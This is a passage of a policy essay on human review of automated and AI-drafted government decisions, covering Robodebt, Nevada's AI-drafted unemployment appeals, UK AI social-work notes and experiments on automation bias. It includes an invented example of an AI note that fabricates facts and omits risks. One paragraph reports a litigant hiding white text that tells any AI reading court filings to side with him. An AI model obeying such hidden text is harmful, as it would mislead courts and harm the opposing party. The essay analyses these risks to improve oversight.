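| PwC | How can DHS improve the process? | Not without legal specialists | DHS paid for a report that PwC never delivered |

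A lack of expertise explains little of this. Carney and Clayton Utz were competent and reached the right answer, and better-qualified reviewers would have received the same response. PwC would probably also have qualified for Canada's list of permitted outside reviewers, which includes specialised vendors.

Glenn's case is different because he had incomplete and misleading information. Seeing the full 2014 advice and the instructions behind it would have made it much harder to omit the legal question. But he still had enough information to be suspicious, and he could have published his doubts without resolving them.

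In each of these reviews, the departments controlled how far the criticism spread. They supplied the documents, chose whether to appeal, and could leave advice or a report unfinished. None of the reviewers could force them to say publicly whether the scheme was lawful. Having several reviews may even have helped the scheme, since an outsider could easily assume that one of them had settled that question.

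### A saving that became a bill

The government settled a class action in 2020. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from DHS's successor, Services Australia, describes a second settlement, which the two sides agreed to in September 2025 after new evidence emerged. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026.

| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money people had already paid | more than 720 |
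| Demands that the government dropped | 400 |
| Compensation under the first settlement | 112 |
| Additional compensation under the second settlement | 475 |
| Applicants' legal costs in the second settlement | 13.5 |
| Administration of the second settlement | up to 60 |

The first three amounts come from RNZ (2025) and add up to about A$1.23 billion. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* puts the 2020 settlement at A$1.8 billion, probably because it counts more of the cancelled debts. The Sun gives the usual total of A$2.4 billion, which is consistent with the A$1.8 billion figure.

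This total includes refunds of money that the government should never have taken and cancelled demands for money it was never owed. Compensation, legal costs and administration make up the remaining A$660 million or so. That amount excludes the cost of running and investigating the scheme, and is about two thirds of the A$1 billion that DHS had hoped to save. The Royal Commission also found that Robodebt had caused several suicides.

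Most people eligible for the second settlement can choose a fixed payment, which the law firm administering the settlement expects to make between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments based on an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averages alone.

### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations on each of these failures:

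- Proposals to ministers should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question.
- Departments should have legal advice finalised within three months or record why they did not.
- Officials should identify tribunal rulings that raise important legal issues and bring them to the attention of senior staff, and the tribunal's successor should publish such rulings.
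- Agencies should have a legal duty to assist the ombudsman, who should have stronger powers to obtain information.
- A public body should be able to audit automated decisions, and departments should make their business rules available to independent experts.

The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote in 2026 that the recommendations on the budget process and cooperation with the ombudsman were in force. These reforms address the events of 2015 and 2017 fairly directly. Ministers who receive the legal advice with the proposal no longer depend on a manager's summary of it, and stronger powers make the ombudsman less reliant on what a department chooses to send.

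Australia has also introduced checks specifically for AI, in an assessment that the Digital Transformation Agency piloted for federal departments. *Internal review and next steps*, part of that assessment, requires legal review of any AI use rated medium or high risk. A governance body inside the department then examines the risks and may recommend against going ahead. If a high risk remains, the department must consider an external review but does not have to commission one.

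Legal review is a sensible requirement, but it would not have stopped Robodebt on its own. DSS had legal advice before the scheme began, and the problem was what officials did with it. The pilot text does not require the lawyers to come from outside the department, so they could face the kind of pressure that, according to the Royal Commission, influenced the 2017 advice. The rule also covers only AI, which may not include a program that divides a yearly income by 26.

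External review under the pilot also leaves the department with much of the control it had over PwC. The department decides whether to have a review, which recommendations to follow and whether to accept the remaining risk. It must record its response to the recommendations, but the section on external review does not require publication of the reviewer's report or prevent the department from excluding the most important question from the reviewer's terms of reference.

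## Officials reviewing text drafted by language models

Authorities in Nevada and the UK have begun to use language models to draft appeal decisions and social work records. These models write by predicting likely words from patterns in their training text. They can make a different mistake in every file, whereas Robodebt made the same one in every case, so anyone who understood one debt could have explained them all. Officials are supposed to find the mistakes in a draft before they sign it, but mistakes are hard to notice in well-written text.

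### One visit and the note about it

George, an invented client, is 82 and lives alone. A social worker visits him to find out whether he needs care at home. An AI tool records their conversation and drafts a note for his file.

| In the recording | In the drafted note |
|---|---|
| He washes himself "most days" and says he manages. | George is managing well at home and washes independently. |
| He has fallen twice since June, both times at night on the way to the toilet. | He has had falls but now uses a walking frame. |
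| His daughter came every day until she moved away in May. Now she comes on Sundays. | His daughter visits regularly and helps with his medication. |
| He sometimes forgets his evening tablets. | |
| | As he is independent and has family support, he does not need home care. |

The walking frame and the help with medication are made up. The note omits the forgotten tablets, the daughter's move and George's falls at night. "Managing well" and "visits regularly" make weak evidence sound better than it is. The conclusion is also poorly reasoned, because a daughter who visits on Sundays can't help George when he falls on a Tuesday night.

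The social worker can check the mention of the walking frame by searching the transcript for it. The note doesn't mention the tablets, so she has no sentence to check and has to reread or remember the whole conversation to notice what is missing. To notice the wrong emphasis and the bad reasoning, she also has to know what puts an 82-year-old at risk.

A tired colleague's note might contain gaps, abbreviations or a question mark next to a mention of a walking frame. A language model produces true and invented sentences in the same way, so they read equally well.

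If the social worker had received a risk score of 7 out of 20 instead of a draft, she would still have had to write down the facts and her reasons, and might have thought about the falls while doing so. The draft supplies the facts, reasons and conclusion, so she can finish simply by agreeing. But a draft is easier to check than a score in one respect, because she can look up a claim such as "uses a walking frame", whereas the Danish caseworkers had no practical way to look up why ASTA had rated someone yellow.

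### What Nevada bought from Google

In Nevada, people who disagree with a decision on their unemployment benefit can appeal to the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR). A referee with knowledge of benefits law holds a hearing and issues a written decision within 30 days. The pandemic left DETR with more than 40,000 pending appeals, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). DETR began working with Google in September 2023.

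State officials approved the contract in August 2024 for roughly $1.38 million, according to Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy and Risk* (2024). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that by March 2026 the total price was $2.6 million, of which DETR had spent about $1.1 million. The two prices may not cover the same work.

DETR uses Google's Vertex AI Studio rather than training a new model. The system relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant passages and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The model receives the hearing transcript and case documents, compares them with earlier cases and state and federal law, and drafts a ruling. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the output as a recommendation to approve,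 deny or modify the earlier decision.

The referee then has to verify the draft's findings and the law it cites before issuing the decision. When DETR tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in some of the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems. Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent a statute, but the search can still return a real statute that does not apply.

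The contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct in nine out of ten cases. At exactly that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would have the wrong outcome, and the referees would have to catch them all. The target also seems to cover only the decision. A draft could reach the right outcome but cite the wrong law or misdescribe a witness's evidence, leaving the claimant with a poor basis for deciding whether to go to court.

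### Hours before, minutes after

Estimates of the time the tool saves have changed considerably since 2024.

| | Decision without the tool | AI draft | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, 2024 | 3 hours | 5 minutes | Not given separately |
| DETR's chief information officer, May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| DETR, March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

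According to the 2026 figures, drafting and checking together take 15 to 35 minutes. This would save more than 80% of the time on a decision that used to take three hours, but a decision that used to take ten minutes would now take longer. The overall saving depends on how many appeals are complex, which the published figures don't include.

The time for the human check has grown the most, which is probably good, because three to five minutes was always too little for a hard case. Hearings can last up to five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a transcript of about 45,000 words, which would take a referee three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even the transcript of a one-hour hearing would take 36 minutes, so a referee with 30 minutes has to rely on memory and look up only some passages.

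Carl Stanfield, the chief information officer, answered this by telling Route Fifty that referees "participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for". This gives them an advantage over VA's raters, who work from records. Attending the hearing helps most with testimony and soon after the hearing, and less with a detail on page 40 of an employer's file.

It helps least with the law. Stanfield also said that referees would not have to research law as intensively, because the AI can find provisions they may never have seen before, which they "simply verify". A referee can quickly confirm that an unfamiliar provision exists, but to confirm that it is the right one, she has to know which others might apply, and this requires the research the tool was meant to reduce.

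### Whether Nevada uses it, and with what results

Stanfield spoke in May 2025 as if the tool were already in use. Nevada DETR's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), describes a "successful implementation" that cut turnaround times by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency. Yet in March 2026 (date confirmed by AP, 2026), DETR was still preparing to introduce the tool "in the coming weeks". Disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, and Sewell said teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

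The earlier figures therefore probably came from tests or a limited trial. The award entry also cites "external validation from the Department of Justice" and that department's timeliness benchmarks, although the Department of Labor is the federal agency that oversees unemployment insurance. The entry may have named the wrong department, which is the kind of plausible error a referee would have to spot in a draft.

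The tool also doesn't account for most of the reduction in the backlog. Outstanding appeals had already fallen to a little over 10,000 by summer 2024, before the contract, according to The Nevada Independent. The pandemic backlog had subsided by the time DETR was ready to launch the tool.

Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reported in September that DETR had since begun to use the tool in the appeals process, so live use probably began between March and August 2026. State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed cases in which the system failed or automation bias may have occurred. The available claims about results therefore come from DETR itself and predate the launch it announced in March. DETR could publish how often referees change a draft, why, and how many decisions courts later overturn.

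### What the critics fear

Fortune (2024) reported critics' warnings that officials would only glance at cases. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts slows down a process designed for speed, while working under a director who has publicly championed the tool. DETR replies that referees keep full authority over every decision. Polish counsellors also had the authority to change a profile but rarely did so.

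The state does not need claimants' consent to use AI in their appeals, and claimants cannot opt out. Driscoll notes that it is unclear whether DETR will tell them. A claimant who knew AI had been used would have a reason to compare the decision with what she said at the hearing, which would give the state a second check at almost no cost.

TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive unemployment benefits* raises the concern that courts may be unable to overturn a ruling based on an AI mistake. US courts often defer to an agency's findings of fact, so an invented fact that the referee misses could be harder to correct than a misread statute. Referees should therefore probably spend more of their 10 to 30 minutes on the facts than on the citations.

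Driscoll also cites *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court case on fair procedure in government benefits. Under its test, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the government's interest in efficiency. A court could estimate that risk only if it knew how many wrong drafts the referees catch. Neal plans to introduce a bill on AI oversight in the legislative session that begins in February 2027.

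### AI notes in UK social work

A social work record may influence many decisions, whereas a Nevada referee's draft covers only one. Colleagues, care panels and courts may rely on the record years later, when nobody remembers the conversation it describes.

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes tools that record a meeting, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template. Products include Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, which the government's AI team built for councils. According to the charity CARE (2026), 85 local authorities use such tools in social care. The social worker has to approve the output and is responsible for it.

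Independent evidence comes mainly from a February 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI. *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a comment by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that the researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, along with senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools.

Some of the errors the study found were "gibberish", which anyone who reads the note will notice. Others were false warnings of suicidal thoughts, which look like something a careful social worker would write. Some of these warnings reportedly reached official records, so either nobody checked those notes or the person checking missed the error. The interviews can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because that would require comparing a sample of notes with their recordings.

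Suppliers market the tools as a way to speed up note-taking and other administration. Many of the social workers agreed that the tools saved time, and some said they could pay more attention to the person in front of them, but these are impressions rather than measurements. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, notes in its account of the study that the time savings were uneven.

Differences in checking explain at least some of this unevenness. Some practitioners spent an hour checking a draft, while others skimmed it and pasted it into the file. Those who skimmed will report saving more time, so a council that asks only about time saved will get its best results from the staff who check least. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that councils' evaluations focus on efficiency rather than effects on people.

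The institute's Imogen Parker argues in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that it is unclear how much review the drafts need and whether the review works. Social workers are fully responsible for their use of AI tools, often with little training or guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). This responsibility gives them a reason to check drafts carefully, but it doesn't give them more time to do so.

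Even a perfect transcript leaves out silence and body language, a concern Parker (2025) raises in *Transcribing trust*. If George looks at the floor for ten seconds before saying that he manages, the tool summarises only his words, which seem confident without the pause. Only the social worker can add the hesitation, and she has to remember to do so while reading a note that already seems complete.

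The British Association of Social Workers has pointed out that writing helps social workers make sense of what they have heard. A tool that writes their notes may therefore also take away some of that thinking, and counting wrong words would not measure this loss.

### What the reviewer needs in front of her

The reviewer needs the source and enough time to read it. For George's note, the source is the recording or transcript, and in Nevada it also includes the employer's documents and the text of the law. Linking each sentence of the draft to the source passage it is based on would help the reviewer find invented facts faster. The links would not help the reviewer find omissions, and a reviewer who read only the linked passages could miss more of them.

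An official reviewing a model's draft also has to see all the text the model received. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins describes a litigant who hid white text on a white background in his court filings, instructing any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the filing. A benefits office that feeds claimants' documents to a model would need software to reveal such text, because an official reading the page would not see it.

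Sometimes the source itself is unreliable. In another of Hopkins's cases, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never worked on them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. They could not have discovered the errors and the false attribution just by reading the AI-generated transcript more carefully.

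Checking drafts can use up the time saved by generating them. If a tool saves ten minutes of writing but an experienced employee spends fifteen minutes checking the text, the office has moved the work to a more expensive person. This may still be worthwhile, for instance if the final record is more complete, but the office should count the checking time before it announces a saving.

The knowledge a reviewer needs depends on the text. A referee must know unemployment law well enough to notice when the draft omits a relevant statute. George's social worker needs to know George, or at least to have been in the room. A manager who approves the note at her desk can correct its grammar and question its reasoning, but she cannot know about the walking frame unless she opens the recording.

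The office also needs to keep the original draft, the signed version and a record of the changes between them. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version. Someone filed the uncorrected version instead. Approval should therefore apply to one specific version, and any later change should require a new approval.

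The office can use the same records to see which mistakes reviewers correct, though not which ones they miss, and to improve the tool. Nevada DETR wants to use referees' decisions and feedback to refine the AI over time. If a decision with a missed error enters the material that the tool learns from or searches, the error could reappear in later drafts as something a referee has already approved.

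### Whose reasons are they?

German law, like Danish law, requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions. The reasons let people understand and challenge a decision, and let a court review it. A language model can write these reasons in seconds, which raises the question of whether an official who signs them has given reasons of her own.

A referee who signs a model's draft without changing it can still have decided the case herself. Judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and this is accepted as long as the judge has considered the case and agrees. If the referee has checked the facts, the law and the conclusion, the draft's reasons become hers. She doesn't have to explain how the model works, because it only sped up the decision and wasn't the reason the claimant lost.

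If an official signs a model's draft decision without checking it, the decision has no real reasons. A model does not necessarily reach a conclusion through the argument it writes down. It might draft a refusal because the claimant's address resembles addresses in earlier refusals, then write a plausible paragraph about missed deadlines. The official did not reach the refusal through that argument either, so the paragraph does not explain how the decision was reached.

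The claimant can't tell these two situations apart, because the letters are identical. A court can't either, unless the authority has records of what the official opened, how long she spent on it and what she changed.

Discretionary decisions, where the law allows more than one outcome, pose a harder problem. Suppose a model recommends the harsher outcome more often for people with foreign names, and each time writes reasons that are accurate and lawful. A conscientious official could agree with all the reasons and still pass on the bias. The authority could discover it by testing the system as a whole, running the same files through the model with only the names changed.

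As a safeguard in individual cases, the official could record her provisional outcome and two or three main grounds before opening the draft. A referee could do this straight after the hearing, in perhaps five minutes. If the draft differed from her notes, she would have to work out which was right. If it matched them, the authority could at least show that she had reached her conclusion before reading the draft.

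## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Ben Green, a US policy scholar who has criticised the rules on human review, argues that lawmakers never checked whether people can follow them. Most of these rules sound sensible, as does asking a referee to note her own view before she opens the AI draft. Researchers have run experiments on some of what reviewers are asked to do, mostly with doctors and staff of private companies.

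### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them only restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Others rely on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, and the strictest ask for "meaningful" oversight. Policymakers usually attach three conditions to that word, and Green compared each with the research available at the time:

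- The official may overrule the algorithm. Judges in several US jurisdictions had this power and often used it to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. Studies also found harsher decisions for Black defendants than for white ones with the same score.
- She understands the system. In several experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. Transparency about how a model worked also made people worse at detecting its errors.
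- She weighs all the relevant information. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

Green also makes a more general argument that goes back to 1980s research on industrial automation. An authority adopts a system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

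This argument is strongest when the reviewer and the system use the same information. A caseworker who is less accurate overall may still know that Anna can't drive. In Allegheny County, hotline staff departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. Green mentions that result but considers it an exception.

His other objection is that oversight rules make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

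Green would keep review but require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and to show evidence that the planned review works, first from experiments with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve this report before the agency could use the algorithm, and the agency would monitor the reviewers afterwards. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, as Anna's does, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

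In 2025 the EDPS took a similar view, calling many common assumptions about human monitoring overly optimistic. I know of no authority in the earlier cases that had to produce the kind of evidence Green describes before launch.

### Imperfect review compared with none

The obvious objection to Green is that a reviewer who misses most errors is still useful to the authority if she corrects more assessments than she makes worse. Evidence that people overlook errors therefore supports Green's argument less strongly than evidence that they overrule correct outputs.

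The Colorado child protection trial by Grimon and Mills supports this reply. Its later version, *Better Together?* (2025), reports a 21% fall in hospital admissions for child injuries, compared with roughly 30% in the earlier paper. It also estimates that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and equitable than the algorithm alone. This estimate had to be calculated because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone.

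The trial also comes close to what Green asks for, because it measured whether workers made better decisions with the tool. The remaining disagreement is about what an authority should do while it has no such evidence. Green would leave most discretionary decisions to people. An authority with a large backlog could answer that waiting also harms claimants, and that its staff make mistakes without AI.

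Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for whether human review works: people take over when the AI fails, people detect its errors, or people and AI together outperform either alone. A reviewer can meet the second standard but fail the third if she catches some errors and introduces as many of her own.

### Wrong advice from a computer or an expert

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on public decisions in 2023, with 605 citizens in the first, 904 citizens in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants judged teachers and received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

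In all three experiments, people followed the algorithm no more often than they followed the expert, which is evidence against a particular tendency to defer to machines.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype, by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

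This result did not replicate among the civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination shortly before the experiment. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in ways unrelated to the scandal, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

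The null result on automation bias concerns the difference between two sources of advice, so it does not rule out that people follow bad advice from both. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier medical experiment by Gaube in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label.

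If a senior colleague reviews the case and Anna's caseworker receives their written conclusion before reading the file, it may influence her as much as the AI assessment did.

### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment on discrimination that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. The experiment concerned hiring and lending, not public benefits, but the participants were professionals in those fields.

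First, 528 people in Germany and Italy played the applicants. They added numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted an applicant's performance. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

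Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and those with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
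| Effect of gender on their choices | Favoured women | Bias disappeared | Favoured men |
| Effect of nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

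The generic AI shifted the choices from favouring women to favouring men despite this very high override rate, which a manager might take as proof of independent judgment. A small shift is enough. If 1,000 choices are evenly split and the AI moves 50 of them from one side to the other, the result is 550 to 450. Most of the professionals would also have earned significantly more if they had always followed either AI.

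German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, but this preference affected their choices about equally with and without AI. This counts against the worry that a biased person would use the AI to discriminate more precisely.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The experiment supports the weaker claim that oversight did not prevent it. People followed the generic AI only loosely, so they probably discriminated less than it would have alone, and removing them could have increased discrimination.

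Participants also had a financial reason to accept the discriminatory advice, because the generic models were about 91–92% accurate and the fair ones about 85%. The researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of people. A benefits officer has no bonus that depends on such predictions. But in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. An official with a target for closed cases may be just as reluctant to challenge an employer's guidelines.

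### Doctors with language models

More recent experiments have tested doctors who use language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The researchers also found that when the physician and the model disagreed, what happened next depended largely on whether the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer.

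| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopts the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician resists the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Citations therefore help only if the model is right often enough. Suppose a physician and a model disagree in 100 cases, and in each case one of them is right. If the model is right in 80, the physician gets about 69 correct answers with supporting citations and 46 without. If the model is right in only 40, she gets 52 with citations and 69 without. Citations improve her results only when the model is right in more than 57 of the cases.

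These figures may exaggerate the effect of the citation itself, because participants judged whether a source supported the answer and may have judged more generously when they already found the answer convincing. Still, the result closely fits Anna's case, since the quotation from her March report was accurate.

Doctors also distrust correct outputs. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the output of a model that reasons in text without using tools. The published counts imply that they trusted 245 outputs, 67 of them wrong, and distrusted 70, 37 of them right. If they had changed all 70, they would have corrected at most 33 errors and spoiled 37 correct outputs, which is slightly worse than no review.

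The physicians did significantly better with an "agentic" model, whose steps included tool use they could verify. This is some evidence that checkable steps help, but the study compared two different models, so the steps may not explain the whole difference. The physicians also only rated outputs and did not treat patients.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials. In an early one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another, doctors with access to GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

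Such doctors have not achieved synergy by the standards of Gaube and colleagues. An authority's reviewers may still add something to a good model, because a social worker who has visited George knows things that no written test case contains. But if reviewers read only the file the AI has already read, they may add nothing.

### Planted errors and rare ones

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out what reviewers catch. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a supposed AI, whose suggestions the researchers had made wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also summarises the experiment.

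| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so an office that judged its reviewers on ordinary cases could easily miss the difference that appeared when the AI was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists were right in fewer than half of the cases with planted errors.

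Two studies of pathologists found much lower rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists became less accurate after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. Only 12 of the 32, or 0.2% of all observations, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output.

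The 0.2% is low partly because the AI in the pathology trial was wrong in only 120 observations. The 12 cases are 10% of those, which is still far better than the result in the mammogram experiment, though the tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison.

The harm from wrong advice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the reviewer follows it anyway. If an AI gets 23 of 1,000 assessments wrong, reviewers who performed like the inexperienced radiologists would leave about 18 errors uncorrected, and reviewers who performed like the very experienced ones would leave about 13. If it gets 300 wrong, which was the error rate in the experiment, they would leave about 241 and 164, so the reviewer's experience matters much more when the AI is often wrong. Real reviewers might also do worse on rare errors, because someone who has seen 40 correct assessments in a row has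 little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Attempts to make review better

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch AI errors. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *AI Consilium*, Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation may help a reviewer who has time to check it against the evidence, but it can also lead a reviewer to stop checking.

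Forming a judgment first has better support. Green cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which asking people to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion could improve the result. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. This does not show that forming a judgment first protects them from wrong advice, which the proposal for Nevada's referees would need it to do.

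Training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to the research Green reviewed. He suggests future research on the training agencies actually give, and on written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides. This means Canada and the EU require training without much evidence of how well it works.

*Stuck on Suggestions* found no change in how often automation bias occurred when participants had less time, though the errors seemed to become more severe. There were few cases of automation bias, so the study could have missed a real effect on frequency. It also tested only one task, with a deadline for each image, so the result may not apply to a reviewer who has too little time for a transcript that takes three hours to read.

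None of these experiments added a second reviewer, so they can't show how many errors a pair would catch. They also didn't test whether planting errors regularly, as the EDPS checklist suggests, keeps reviewers more alert. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Planted errors would provide some of that feedback, which is a good reason to try them.

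### Which kinds of competence have a measured effect

Experience in the subject has the clearest measured effect. When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many cases correctly as inexperienced ones. The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

There is much less evidence that knowing about the system helps reviewers catch its errors. The professionals given discriminatory advice knew that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair advice. A warning about a specific weakness, such as a bias toward optimistic reports, might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

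Awareness of discrimination may explain why the Dutch civil servants did not follow stereotypes, but this explanation was proposed after the results were known. Seniority and the confidence to disagree are still only assumed to help reviewers catch errors. Researchers have studied the power to overrule the AI more, and people often used it in harmful ways.

Even the result on experience doesn't show who should check Anna's assessment, because all the radiologists were doctors, while an authority has to choose between a caseworker without medical training, a general physician and a rheumatologist. To compare them, the authority could take closed claims with a well-established outcome, remove one important report from the AI's summary of each, give the same files to all three, and count how many of the missing reports each of them notices.

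## What review costs and when it pays

A rheumatologist would probably notice more missing reports than a caseworker would, but her time costs more, so an authority with 10,000 claims has to decide how many she should read. The right number depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how many of its errors she corrects, and how much harm a wrong decision does.

### What an authority pays for

Reviewers' pay is the easiest cost to see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes $40 an hour, including benefits, for experienced staff who check US food aid claims. At that rate, a 45-minute file review costs $30. The average wage for such eligibility work was $24.92 an hour in 2023.

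Training costs more when staff don't stay. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports on 2022 research in which 52% of the UK's health and disability benefit assessors left each year, and 40% of new recruits left during training. At those rates, a contractor that needs 100 assessors has to start training about 87 people a year to replace those who leave.

Contractors also bring costs beyond their fees, because an authority has to run a tender and then check the work. The UK Department for Work and Pensions buys about 2 million assessments a year from private suppliers and pays for a separate contract to assure their clinical quality and provide training, described in its *Functional Assessment Clinical Assurance and Training Services (FACATS)* (2025). Prices can also rise once an authority depends on a supplier. The National Audit Office's *Contracted-out health and disability assessments* (2016) estimated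 that the average cost of one type of UK assessment rose by 65%, from £115, after a new supplier took over the service in 2015.

Review also delays decisions, including correct ones. Reviewers change some correct assessments to wrong ones and leave some errors uncorrected, and figures for spending on review don't include either harm.

### The break-even error rate

Five quantities are enough for a rough calculation:

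- e is the share of AI assessments that are wrong.
- d is the share of wrong assessments that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the share of correct assessments that she spoils.
- c is the cost of one review.
- L is the loss from one wrong decision.

A review corrects an error with probability ed and spoils a correct assessment with probability (1 − e)f. Each of these changes the loss by L, so:

net benefit per review = edL − (1 − e)fL − c

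Setting this to zero and collecting the terms with e gives e(dL + fL) = c + fL, and therefore:

break-even error rate = (c + fL) / (dL + fL)

If the AI system is wrong less often than this, review costs more than it saves. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives a very similar rule. It uses a single error rate after review instead of the d and f in the formula above. Separating d and f is useful because a reviewer who misses errors needs different help from one who sees errors that aren't there.

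The table applies the formula to 10,000 cases, using an invented error rate of 5% and an invented loss of 2,000 per wrong decision. Without review, 500 decisions would be wrong.

| Reviewer | c | d | f | Net benefit per review | Break-even error rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, attentive | 30 | 60% | 1% | +11 | 4.1% | 295 |
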